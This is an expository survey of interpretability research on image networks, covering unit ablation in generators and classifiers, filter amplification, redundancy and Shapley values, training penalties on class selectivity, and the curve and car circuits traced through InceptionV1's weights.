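Removing units can also improve a generator. For *GAN Dissection*, people took about ten minutes to look at the ten images that most strongly activated each of the 512 units in one layer and pick out 20 units whose images had visible flaws. The researchers then generated 10,000 images in which these units were highly active, both with the units intact and with them removed.

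They scored the results with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the activations that generated and real images produce in an image classifier. A lower score means the two sets are more alike. Removing the 20 units lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters judged the repaired image more realistic than the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for random removals. *On the Units of GANs* supports the same conclusion with the same kind of test, reporting that the FID fell from 52.87 to 32.11 and that raters preferred the repaired images 79.0% of the time.

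These results are convincing because people chose the units by looking at images, before anyone had measured the effect of removing them. An automatic method that scored each unit by the FID of the images that activated it most also worked, and 10 of its 20 worst-scoring units were among those people had picked. However, the gains apply to images chosen because the faulty units were active in them, so the average image would probably improve less.

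### Why generators gave clearer results

The generator results seem clearer than the ski resort result, but the effects were not larger. Removing 20 units from VGG-16 eliminated 89% of its advantage over chance on ski resorts, while removing 20 units from the generator eliminated 53% of the tree pixels in its images of churches. The researchers had chosen the ski resort units for their effect and the tree units for their overlap with trees, which probably explains some of the difference.

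The main advantage of a generator over a classifier is that its output shows the object itself. If removing tree units makes trees disappear but leaves buildings unchanged, anyone can see that the units are labeled correctly. A scene classifier outputs only a scene category, so researchers must infer a tree unit's role from whether removing it changes the prediction from "ski resort" to another category. That change could also happen because the unit responds to something other than trees on ski slopes.

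The two kinds of network also need different information. Bau and colleagues studied the generator instead of the discriminator because a generator must represent everything it draws, while a discriminator only has to learn what distinguishes real images from generated ones. A scene classifier likewise only has to represent what helps separate its classes. It might recognise a ski resort from snow and lifts without representing the trees in any detail.

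In a generator, researchers can also activate the door units at one position and look for a door at the matching position in the image. The effect of a local change is harder to trace in a classifier because its later layers merge all the positions into one list of class scores.

Even in generators, many units are hard to name. When people described the 512 units in one layer of a living room generator, at least half of the descriptions agreed for only 201 units. The experiments on trees, doors and windows used units that matched an object well, so they reveal little about the rest of the layer.

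### Amplifying filters thirtyfold or more

In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tried to change a classifier's prediction by making selected filters more active. They mainly wanted to build a searchable database of what each part of a network does, and this experiment tested whether the database returned the right filters. The network was small, with 224 filters in three convolutional layers and 84.66% accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

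For each target class, such as dogs, the database returned 8 filters that responded more strongly to that class than to any other. The researchers then gave the network a photograph from a different class and multiplied the activations of these filters by 30, 50 or 70. They counted a trial as a success if the network's answer changed to the target class and the probability of that class rose by more than 0.1. The 90 pairs of different starting and target classes, each tested at three levels of amplification, made 270 trials.

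The selected filters succeeded in 76.3% of trials, compared with an average of 6.7% for random sets of eight filters. Filters chosen for their selectivity alone, without the rule that the target must be their strongest class, succeeded in 58.9%. The rule helps because classes share filters. Filter 81 in the last convolutional layer responds strongly to dogs and weakly to cats, so amplifying it to change a classification from dog to cat can instead increase the network's confidence in the dog class.

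Such large multipliers show which class a filter pushes towards, but not how much it normally contributes, because even a filter that contributes almost nothing can change the classification if it is amplified enough. Suppose that on a photograph of a truck, the "truck" score is 10 and the "dog" score is 4, of which a dog filter contributes 0.2. Multiplying the filter's activation by 50 adds 9.8 to the dog score, which rises to 13.8, so the network classifies the photograph as "dog". Multiplying it by 10 adds only 1.8, and the classification remains "truck".

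In the experiment, the success rate rose from 44% with activations multiplied by 10 to about 80% with activations multiplied by 70 or more. The system's default factor for interactive use is only 1.5. Chouman and colleagues eventually changed the answer for 88 of the 90 pairs, but only by trying other photographs, repeated amplification and factors as high as 1,000 on the pairs whose answers had not changed at first. The 76.3% figure is fairer because they fixed its conditions in advance.

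The comparison with random filters shows that the choice of filters matters. It doesn't establish Chouman and colleagues' suggestion that the network works normally under such amplification, because a random set counts as a success only if it changes the answer to one particular class out of nine. If random amplification changed the answer in 60% of trials and the new answers were spread evenly over the nine other classes, it would reach the target class in 6.7% of trials, the rate they observed. Reporting how often random amplification changed the answer at all would settle this.

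Chouman and colleagues also say that failures were concentrated among similar classes, such as airplanes and automobiles, but their figures are hard to reconcile with this. Turning animals into vehicles had the lowest success rate, at 36%, compared with 51% for turning one vehicle into another. The rates they give for the four combinations of animals and vehicles also average about 54% over the 90 pairs, although they report an overall rate of 72% across all levels of amplification.

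Removing filters gave more informative results. The researchers took 100 correctly classified photographs from each class and set the 8 filters for that class to zero. Accuracy fell by 38.3 points, compared with 3.6 points for random filters. Zero is a common activation in a ReLU network, so setting filters to zero is a much less extreme change than multiplying by 50. The researchers had also chosen the filters by what they responded to, not by how much damage their removal caused, so the selection did not guarantee the result.

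The difference between selected and random filters grew from 11.2 points with 3 filters to 25.3 with 5 and 34.7 with 8, which suggests that several filters contribute to recognising each class. The difference was only 4.7 points for deer. Fewer filters were selective for deer than for any other class, so the network may recognise deer mainly through filters that respond more strongly to other animals.

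## What ablation misses, and experiments that change training

Removing a unit may leave a network's performance unchanged even if the network normally uses that unit, because another unit may carry the same information or a later one may make up for the loss. Ablation can also make an unused unit seem important, because the value substituted for the unit's activation can itself harm performance. Some researchers have tried to get around these problems by removing units in many combinations, while Leavitt and Morcos instead changed how the network learns.

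### Two units with the same feature

Suppose units A and B both detect wheels, and both have activation 5 on a photograph of a car. The network's score for "car" depends on them as follows:

score = 5 − max(0, 5 − A − B)

A network can compute this with a single ReLU unit, which supplies the second term. The score then responds to removals like this:

| Removed | A | B | Score for "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
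| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either neuron alone doesn't change the score, even though the score depends entirely on the pair. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. If either child hadn't thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, so a simple counterfactual test identifies neither throw as a cause.

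Mueller recommends switching units on as well as off. On a photograph without wheels, A, B and the score are all 0, but raising either unit to 5 raises the score to 5. Bau and colleagues ran this kind of test with door units.

Measuring how much information a unit carries about the class does not solve the problem. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, point out that two units with identical outputs both get a high information score, even though the network could do without either one if the other's outgoing weights were larger. They also describe the reverse case. Suppose there are two classes and two units, each unit is on for half of the images in each class, and an image belongs to the first class exactly when only one of the units is on. Neither unit alone carries any information about the class, but together they determine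 it. A ranking by information would put both units at the bottom, whereas ablation would detect their importance because the network could only guess after losing either one.

### Removing several units

To look for redundancy, Amjad and colleagues trained small, fully connected networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. They ranked the units in each layer by how informative or selective each one was, then removed them in order. In the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, 100 of the 500 units were enough for full accuracy, but the network kept some ability to classify images until about 250 had been removed. The third hidden layer did not show this redundancy. About 70 of its 250 units were active, and removing those disabled the network, while removing all the others made almost no difference.

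The figures of 100 and 250 differ partly because one refers to full accuracy and the other to none. Still, the layer must be somewhat redundant, because the network could classify some images without the top 100 units and didn't need the others when it had those 100. The 20 units for ski resorts in VGG-16 behaved more like the third layer, since removing them nearly eliminated the network's ability to recognise that class.

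Amjad and colleagues found that, within a layer, removing the most informative units generally did more damage than removing random ones. This seems to conflict with Morcos and colleagues, who found no relationship between selectivity and importance in the later layers of their networks. Batch normalization may explain some of the difference. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and when Amjad and colleagues added it and dropout to theirs, the relationship became unclear there too.

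In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) tested pairs of units directly. They trained a very small network on handwritten digits, with 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. With so few units, the network had little redundancy. Removing one first-layer unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 points from 94.6%, though removing another lowered it by only 1.4. Removing some pairs together did more damage than the two separate removals combined. For one pair, the network still recognised more than half of the images of the digit 6 after losing either unit alone, but not after losing both.

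Meyes and colleagues took this as evidence that both units represented the same features, but it could also happen if the units represented different features. Suppose the score for "6" is the sum of a loop unit and a curve unit, each contributing 5, and the next highest score is 4. Removing either unit alone leaves a score of 5, so the answer is still right, but removing both leaves 0, and the answer is wrong. Accuracy depends only on which score is highest, so it can't distinguish this case from two copies of one feature. The score itself can, because removing either unit lowers it from 10 to 5. Mueller suspects that most cases are additive like this one, and that truly redundant causes may be rarer.

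Retraining is another way to test how much a network can do without. Meyes and colleagues removed a random quarter of the filters from one layer of VGG-19, retrained the network with the earlier layers frozen, and repeated this until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone. They did this for the two layers where removing filters had done the most harm. Most of the recovery came within one pass through the training images. At the end, the share of images for which the correct class was among the network's top five answers was less than 4 percentage points lower than before.

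Removing those filters hurt the original network, so they had mattered to it, but after retraining the network could do the task without them. The experiment doesn't show whether the remaining filters already held the missing information, because retraining may have created new features.

### Choosing the replacement value

No replacement value is neutral for every unit. Suppose a unit has activation 10 on a tenth of all images and 0 on the rest. Its average is 1, a value it never has. Setting the unit to 0 changes the input to later layers for only a tenth of the images, but setting it to 1 changes that input for all of them. In a layer of 100 such units, a typical image activates 10 of them strongly. If an experimenter sets all 100 to their average, every unit is slightly active at once, a pattern that the later layers never received in training.

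A unit whose activation is always between 7 and 9 would carry little information about the image, but the later layers were trained with its value near 8. Setting it to 0 could therefore do great damage and make the unit look important. Replacing its activation with the average would be better here.

Morcos and colleagues found that replacing a unit's activations with their average did more damage than setting them to zero in their CIFAR-10 networks, even though they calculated a separate average for every position in each feature map. Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this in general. Zero did less damage in their ReLU networks trained with dropout, but the average sometimes did less in other networks, and the result also depended on the layer and the order in which they removed units.

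In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) replaced an ablated unit's activation with its average to keep the typical strength of the signal that a layer passes on. Mueller considers zero hard to justify unless it is a unit's default value, but also gives an example, from Neel Nanda, in which the average fails. If the activations of two units always lie on a circle when plotted against each other, replacing both with their averages puts them at the centre, a point that no image produces.

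A third option is to copy the unit's activation from a different image. The unit can take this value, but the combination with other units' values may be unrealistic. If one image puts the two units at (1, 0) and another puts them at (0, 1), copying only the second unit's value into the first image gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

The choice of replacement value matters more for claims about how much a single unit contributes than for comparisons between sets of units given the same replacement, such as Bau and colleagues' comparison of faulty and random units in a generator. A large effect is more convincing if it appears with both zero and the average as replacements.

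### Units that matter only when another is gone

A network can also compensate for damage as it happens. Suppose unit A has activation 5, and unit B in a later layer has activation max(0, 3 − A). The score is A + B. Normally B is 0 and the score is 5. Removing A raises B to 3, so the score falls to 3 and A's effect appears to be 2, although A was supplying all 5 points. Removing B alone changes nothing, but removing it after A is gone lowers the score from 3 to 0.

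In Mueller's version of the story, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock reaches it first. Billy's rock breaks nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. Philosophers call this preemption. The known examples Mueller cites come from language models, in which some components become important only after an experimenter disables others. It is unclear how common such backups are in image classifiers.

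The architecture limits where backups can be. In a simple network such as VGG-16, removing a unit cannot change the activations of other units in the same layer, because they all take their input from the layer below. A backup that activates in response to the removal must therefore be in a later layer. Removing many units from conv5_3 accounts for copies within that layer, but not for backups in the three fully connected layers above it.

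### Groups of selective and active units

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, grouped units with similar responses to choose which to remove together in AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, all trained on ImageNet. For each class and layer, they measured every unit's selectivity and magnitude. Selectivity was the difference between the unit's average activation on the class and on other classes, and magnitude was its average activation on all images. They divided the layer's units into four equal groups by selectivity, then divided each of those into four by magnitude, which gave 16 groups of equal size.

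They then set one group at a time to zero and recorded the deficit, the number of places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes. A drop from first place to 31st, for example, was a deficit of 30. In all four networks, removing the group with the highest selectivity and the highest magnitude did the most damage on average. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, removing it lowered the bookcase class by almost 300 places. For the junco, a small bird, the deficit did not exceed 60 in any layer. Removing neighbouring groups usually did far less damage, though some other groups also mattered in MobileNetV2 and ResNet101.

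This helps explain why the selectivity index predicted damage so poorly. The index depends only on the ratio between two averages, not their size. A unit that averages 0.08 on bookcases and 0.002 on everything else has an index of 0.95, but setting it to zero removes almost no activity. A unit that averages 8 and 2 has an index of only 0.6, but setting it to zero removes a hundred times as much activity on bookcases.

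Magnitude therefore matters partly because setting a unit's activations to zero is a bigger change when they are large. That can't be the whole explanation, because ablating very active units with low selectivity for a class usually did less damage to the network's performance on that class.

Hayne and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on each group of units. Groups that responded either much less or much more to a class than to others were very useful to this classifier. Yet removing the units that responded less had no effect on the network's ability to recognise the class. This is direct evidence that a separate classifier can rely on units that the network hardly needs for the same class. The evidence is broadest for AlexNet, where they tested 50 classes, compared with 8 in each of the other networks.

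### Sharing credit between units

Ghorbani and Zou dealt with redundancy by testing each filter in many partly damaged networks instead of only in the intact one. Let N be the set of all n filters, and let V(S) be the network's performance when only the filters in S work normally and all the others are fixed at their average. The Shapley value of filter i is

φ_i = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

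The sum runs over every subset S that doesn't contain filter i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such subsets with the same size as S. The formula averages what the filter adds to subsets of each size, then averages those results over the sizes. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate.

For the two wheel units, the score is 0 with neither unit and 5 with one or both. Adding unit A raises the score by 5 when B is absent and by 0 when B is present, so A's Shapley value is (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, and B's is the same. Removing one unit at a time would have assigned zero to both.

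However, a Shapley value does not show why a unit matters. If the score were 5 only when both units worked, adding A would raise the score by 0 without B and by 5 with B, so A's value would again be 2.5. Two interchangeable units therefore get the same values as two indispensable ones, and we can distinguish the cases only by removing the units both separately and together.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Inception-v3, the network that Ghorbani and Zou studied, has 17,216 filters, so the exact formula requires testing 2^17,215 subsets for each one. Instead, they put the filters in a random order, removed them one by one, and recorded how much performance dropped at each step. A filter's average drop over all possible orders is its Shapley value, so they could estimate it from a sample of orders. To save time, they stopped each run once accuracy had collapsed, usually after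 about a tenth of the filters were gone, and kept sampling only the filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. The calculation still took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each, or about 25,000 core-hours.

Removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing 30 lowered it to chance level. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou ranked the filters on one half of the validation images and measured the damage on the other half, so luck in the selection doesn't explain the result.

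Thus about 0.1% of the filters can be necessary for nearly everything the network does. But these filters are not for particular classes. Many of the top 100 were in the early layers, where the most important filters responded to patterns such as white against black or vertical stripes, and every later layer depends on them. Fixing such a filter at its average also gives all the later layers unfamiliar input, which may cause part of the collapse. Even so, a network can depend on a few units that don't explain how it tells a zebra from a police van.

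Ghorbani and Zou calculated separate filter values for single classes, excluding the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. They reported results for carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells. Removing the top 40 filters for one of these classes greatly reduced the network's ability to recognise it but left overall accuracy intact. This worked less well when they chose filters by the damage from removing each one alone. One of the critical zebra filters responded to diagonal stripes. One dumbbell filter responded to dumbbell shapes, and another to people with visible arms, who often appear in photographs of dumbbells.

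These class results are less precise than the overall ones because the researchers had only 25 images per class for choosing the filters and another 25 for measuring the damage. For carousels, removing 10 filters reduced accuracy to 20%, or five correct images, and removing 20 reduced it to 8%, or two.

Ghorbani and Zou also tested whether dropout would spread a network's computation more evenly across its filters. They trained a smaller network with 50% dropout to classify faces by gender. It withstood the removal of filters better than a copy trained without dropout, but removing the top 30 filters still disabled it.

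### Penalising selectivity during training

Even a perfect ablation experiment would only show what an already trained network depends on. Leavitt and Morcos wanted to know whether networks have to learn class-selective units at all. They added a term for selectivity to the loss that training minimizes:

loss = −Σ y_c log ŷ_c − α · μ_SI

The first term is the usual one and is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. Here y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the probability the network gives class c. In the second term, μ_SI is the network's average selectivity index. Leavitt and Morcos averaged the index over the units in each layer, then over the layers, so that the later layers, which have more units, would not dominate. They left out the output layer because its units have to be selective for classes.

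A negative α penalizes selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and a larger magnitude strengthens the effect. With α = −1, for example, an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss, so training tends to reduce selectivity. The method works because the selectivity index changes smoothly with the weights, so the training procedure can calculate which weight adjustments would lower it.

Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for each value of α. Their main results for reduced selectivity were:

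| Network and images | Change in average selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 times lower (0.35 to 0.22) | From 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 times lower (0.35 to 0.12) | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 2.5 times lower | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times lower | About 2 points lower |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | About 1 point lower |

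Rewarding selectivity, by contrast, lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, even at the weakest setting tested. At α = 5, accuracy was only about 25%. When the penalty and the reward both had a strength of 2, networks trained with the penalty were about 6 percentage points more accurate than those trained with the reward. Units that had completely stopped responding did not explain the drops in accuracy.

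The 20-fold reduction is the most informative result because a moderate reduction in the average could leave some very selective units in place. ResNet20 started with an average index of 0.22. Cutting this by a factor of 2.5 gives 0.09, and up to about a tenth of the units could still have an index of 0.9. A 20-fold cut gives 0.011, which lowers that maximum to about one unit in 80. The network lost only about 2 points of accuracy after the 20-fold cut, so it can evidently classify these images almost as well with hardly any class-selective units.

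The 2-point gain on Tiny ImageNet is harder to interpret. Leavitt and Morcos concluded that the selectivity that networks normally learn can limit their performance. But a penalty can also improve accuracy on new images by reducing overfitting, whatever it penalises. Comparing the selectivity penalty with an equally strong penalty on an unrelated property of the activations would help separate the two explanations.

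This is consistent with the finding that removing a bed unit hurts the recognition of bedrooms. Leavitt and Morcos's experiment shows that selective units are not necessary for the task if a network is trained differently, but a network trained in the ordinary way may still rely on the ones it has.

### Did the selectivity move to other directions?

A network could satisfy the penalty without changing much, by spreading each class over several units. Suppose one unit has activation 1 on cats and 0 on dogs, and another has 0 on cats and 1 on dogs. Both have a selectivity index of 1. Now replace them with two mixtures:

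u₁ = cat + dog
u₂ = cat + 2 × dog

On cats, both mixtures are 1. On dogs, u₁ is 1 and u₂ is 2. Their selectivity indices are 0 and 0.33, so the average falls from 1 to 0.17. But the next layer can still recover the dog signal exactly by computing u₂ − u₁, so the selectivity remains in a direction that no longer matches a single unit.

Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways. One was canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of units in one network that best match weighted sums in another. Mixing the units as in the example doesn't change the result, as long as the mixing is reversible. If the penalty only mixed the units, penalised networks should resemble ordinary networks as closely as they resemble each other. They were less similar to ordinary networks at every penalty strength except the weakest one for ResNet18, so the penalty had changed what the layers represent.

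This doesn't establish that the layers had become less selective, so the researchers also searched for the rotation of each layer that made its axes most selective. They found the rotation with one set of images and measured selectivity on another. The stronger the penalty, the less selective the axes were, even after the best rotation. The rotated axes were always more selective than the units, as expected, since the search was for the most selective axes.

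The index requires positive numbers, but rotated activations can be negative, so Leavitt and Morcos added a constant to each direction to make its lowest value zero. This changes the index. For example, averages of 8 and 2 give 0.6, but adding 10 to both gives (18 − 12)/(18 + 12), or 0.2. The absolute figures for directions and units are therefore not strictly comparable. The downward trend is more reliable, because the researchers treated every penalised network in the same way.

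The trend did not extend to the last two convolutional layers, where the best rotation recovered about as much selectivity with the penalty as without it. That makes sense because the output layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of its inputs, so by that point the classes must be easy to separate along some directions, even if no single unit separates them.

### Classes, wheels and edges

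These results all concern class selectivity. A unit can be highly selective for an image feature and still have a class selectivity of zero. If vertical edges are equally common in all ten CIFAR-10 classes, a unit that responds only to vertical edges has the same average activation for every class. The penalty would not suppress this unit, however important it was.

Parts of objects are an intermediate case. Suppose a wheel unit averages 8 on the two classes with wheels, cars and trucks, and 0 on the other eight. Its average over the nine classes other than its preferred one is 8/9, or 0.89, so its index is (8 − 0.89)/(8 + 0.89) = 0.8. A strong penalty would discourage such a unit almost as much as a pure car detector. The networks with a 20-fold reduction therefore probably had few such units, though Leavitt and Morcos did not measure selectivity for parts. The results are least informative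 about features that occur in every class.

In *Causal importance of orientation selectivity for generalization in image recognition* (2018), Jumpei Ukita studied units that respond to edges at a particular angle, as many cells in the visual cortex do. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Ukita found that convolutional networks with more of these orientation-selective units generalized better, and that removing the most selective units harmed accuracy more than removing the least selective ones. Amjad and colleagues add that this held for the early layers, while removing filters from deeper layers had little overall effect.

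Ukita's findings are compatible with the results on class selectivity. Early layers extract features that many classes share, so a unit there can be important to the whole network without favouring any class. But Ukita removed units from trained networks, so the experiments don't show whether a network has to learn orientation-selective units or could work with a different set of early features. Penalising orientation selectivity during training would test this.

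Changing training can also encourage a property of units, such as invariance, where a neuron responds to an object in the same way whatever its orientation or lighting. In *Three approaches to facilitate invariant neurons and generalization to out of distribution* (2022), training for much longer, adjusting a setting of batch normalization, and directly enforcing invariance in an intermediate layer all produced more invariant neurons. All three also improved recognition of objects in unfamiliar orientations and lighting, in some cases by more than 20%. The first two methods change many things about a network besides invariance, so the third is the best evidence that invariance itself helps. But the third method acts on a whole layer at once, so it does not isolate the contribution of any single invariant neuron.

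## Circuits traced through the weights of InceptionV1

Removing a unit can show that a network depends on it, but not how the network computes the unit's activation or what later layers do with it. Explaining a whole network through its units requires knowing both. In 2018, Chris Olah began looking for such explanations in networks' weights, and a team at OpenAI extended the work, mostly on InceptionV1. From 2020, the online journal Distill published the results in a series called Circuits, whose goal was to examine each of that network's roughly 10,000 units.

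In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they described as deliberately speculative. The first was that people can understand a network's features, which they defined as directions in a layer, though most of their examples were single units. The second was that people can also understand circuits, which are sets of features and the weights that connect them. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different networks, but they had only anecdotal evidence for this, such as curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet. The first two claims rest most heavily on a close study of ten units.

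### Ten units that respond to curves

The ten units are in layer 3b, the last of the five layers the team called early vision. Each seemed to detect curves at a different angle. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tried to show that the units respond to curves themselves, not to something that tends to accompany them, and that colour, texture and size make little difference. They also tried to show that the units have no important second function and together cover every angle.

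They began with synthesized images. Every image optimized to activate one of these units contained curves, even when the program had to produce several images that differed from one another.

For one unit, 3b:379, they also examined photographs across the whole range of activations. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly each activated the unit. The patches that activated it most contained clear curves at the expected angle, and those that activated it less contained curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Near zero, most patches showed straight lines or no curves. The lowest values, measured before ReLU set them to zero, came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away. This is much better evidence for a unit's name than its 60 strongest images, because it includes the weak responses that Gale and colleagues found troublesome in AlexNet.

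The weak responses were a problem here too. The unit was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the patches that activated it weakly had no curve that Cammarata could see. Strong responses are so rare that most of the patches labelled as curves also seemed to produce a weak response or none. Cammarata and colleagues attributed this at least partly to labelling errors, so they did not calculate what share of curves the unit detects.

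Instead, they weighted each response by its strength. If a unit has activation 1 on 300 patches and activation 30 on 10 patches, weak responses are 30 times as common, but each group contributes 300 to the unit's total output. By this measure, patches labeled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output of 3b:379.

Some of those patches may contain curves too faint for a person to notice. To check, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied the activations in the layer below by the weights leading to 3b:379, then synthesized an image from the result. Many of these images showed subtle curves. However, the unit's main inputs are line and curve units, so an image built from them will tend to contain lines and curves even if the patch does not. The method is better at showing where in a patch the response came from than at proving that the patch contains a curve.

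When the researchers rotated photographs that activated one curve unit, its activation gradually fell while that of the next unit rose. The ten units left some gaps between angles, and other units that respond to curves at two angles helped to fill them. The researchers also drew artificial curves, some of which raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and brightness had little effect on activation. Sharp corners produced weaker responses than curves, and rounding off a corner made the response stronger.

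The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in a curve's angle or curvature could shift a unit's activation by several standard deviations. "Curve detector" is a good description of what these units respond to, but their responses are not very stable.

### Building a curve from smaller curves

Once researchers know what the units in two neighbouring layers respond to, they can try to interpret the weights between them. A curve unit in layer 3b receives input from layer 3a in two steps, with a ReLU between them. Olah and colleagues ignored this ReLU and multiplied the weights of the two steps together. This gives an approximate 5 by 5 grid of weights from each 3a unit to the curve unit, with one weight for each relative position.

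Some units in 3a already detect curves, though less cleanly. In the grid from a 3a curve unit at the same angle, the large positive weights form an arc shaped like the curve itself. The weights from a 3a unit for the opposite curve are negative along this arc. The 3b unit therefore activates when many small pieces of curve lie along this arc and face the right way.

Suppose the arc covers five positions. The weight at each is 1 for the matching 3a unit and −1 for the opposite one, and the bias is −8. A good curve that gives the matching unit activation 4 at all five positions produces 5 × 4 − 8 = 12. A straight line that follows the arc only briefly might give it activation 4 at two positions, which produces 2 × 4 − 8 = 0. An opposite curve that gives the opposite unit activation 4 at two positions produces −8 − 8 = −16, which ReLU changes to 0. The totals before ReLU (12, 0 and −16) have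 the same order as the responses of 3b:379 to photographs.

The network builds features in the same way over several layers. The first layers detect edges, the third combines them into lines and very small curves, and 3a and 3b assemble larger curves. Curve units in 3a also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, which *Curve Detectors* calls "echoes". The echoes are absent in 3b, probably because of the negative weights from opposite curves. The layer after 3b uses the curve units to build detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes.

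The weights for one curve unit are roughly a rotated copy of the weights for the next, so anyone who understands one unit largely understands the whole family. Olah estimates that such symmetries can simplify early circuits by a factor of up to 50.

This account describes the large weights. Olah and colleagues acknowledge many smaller ones whose role they do not understand. Layer 3a has 256 units, so a single 3b unit can have 256 × 25 = 6,400 of these multiplied-out weights. Thousands of small contributions could add up to something important, and reading the weights by eye can't rule this out.

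### Replacing the learned weights

A stricter test is to build the circuit from the explanation alone. Olah wrote a short program that set the weights of an artificial version by hand. In the 2020 conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah said the program recreated hundreds of units over five layers, from the input to the curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters. Olah avoided looking at the original weights while first writing the program, so the result was not just a copy.

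Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, compared the artificial units with the learned ones on drawn curves and found that their responses were similar across a range of angles and sizes. They then tested whether the rest of InceptionV1 could use the artificial units. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021), in *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP*, summarizes the outcome:

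| Curve units in InceptionV1 | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned units intact | – |
| Set to zero | 3.3% loss |
| Replaced by the hand-written circuit | About half of that loss recovered |

Setting the units to zero, an ordinary ablation, shows that later layers depend on something in the units' output, but the 3.3% loss could come from removing information about curves, a faint secondary signal or just a typical level of activity. Replacing the units with a hand-written circuit tests a specific account of what they compute. If the circuit recovered the whole loss, any behaviour the account omits would be unimportant to accuracy, at least on the images tested.

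The artificial units recovered only half of the lost accuracy, and Christiano gives several reasons for caution. The sample was small enough that noise could have produced much of the effect. Replacing the units' activity with zero may also be especially harmful, in which case even a crude imitation of their usual statistics might recover half the loss. A good control would connect the artificial units in the wrong order, so that a detector for one angle replaced the learned detector for another. Their average activity would stay about the same, but their information about angles would be wrong. If accuracy recovered just as much, little of the recovery could be attributed to the explanation of the curve algorithm.

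The artificial circuit worked only in greyscale, whereas InceptionV1 classifies colour photographs, so the missing half doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation was wrong. Christiano expected a better version to recover more, and thought that replacing parts of a network without loss would be stronger evidence about how networks work than any then available. The preliminary experiment shows how to obtain such evidence and gives an encouraging first result.

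### A car detector that feeds dog detectors

Higher in the network, Olah and colleagues found a circuit for cars. Three units in layer 4b respond to car windows, car bodies and wheels, and all three feed a car unit in layer 4c. The weights match the layout of a car, so windows near the top of the car unit's field of view raise its activation, as do wheels near the bottom, while a wheel above a window would lower it.

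The car unit combines named parts into a named object, as one would hope to find in a circuit. Its strongest connections then lead to a number of units in layer 4d that mainly respond to dogs, rather than to another unit for cars. The network thus mixes a clean signal for "car" with signals for something unrelated.

Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it allows a layer to store more features than it has units. They reason that cars and dogs seldom appear in the same photograph, so later layers can usually determine which of the two a unit's activation indicates. The weights are good evidence that the network first separates cars from dogs and then mixes them, but they aren't evidence that it does so in order to store more features.

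The example complicates any attempt to explain the network unit by unit. "Dog detector" accurately describes what most strongly activates one of these units, but it leaves out the unit's part in recognising cars. Removing the unit might reduce accuracy on some classes of car as well as some breeds of dog. This could be one reason why, when Zhou and colleagues removed a unit, accuracy often fell most on a class other than the unit's preferred one.

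Unit 55 in layer 4e is an even clearer mixture. It responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. The synthesized images show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things, rather than a visual pattern that cat faces and car fronts share. Olah and colleagues call units that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. *Feature Visualization* discussed this unit in 2017 but listed foxes instead of cats' legs, so even people who agree that a unit is polysemantic may list different meanings for it.

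Polysemantic units make weights much harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight links 25 pairs of meanings. A positive weight might exist because wheels are evidence for cars, while its effects on the other 24 pairs are unwanted. Olah and colleagues hoped to "unfold" such units into separate features, and other researchers later tried this in InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders. In the 2020 talk, Olah said it was an open question how common polysemantic units are.

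### How much of the network the team explained

Olah said in that talk that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units "quite well". The share was about 80% in early vision, the five early layers whose units respond to edges, textures and simple shapes. Those layers have 1,056 units, so they account for about 845 of the 3,000. The remaining 2,150 or so make up about 24% of the roughly 8,950 units in later layers, which are closer to the network's output.

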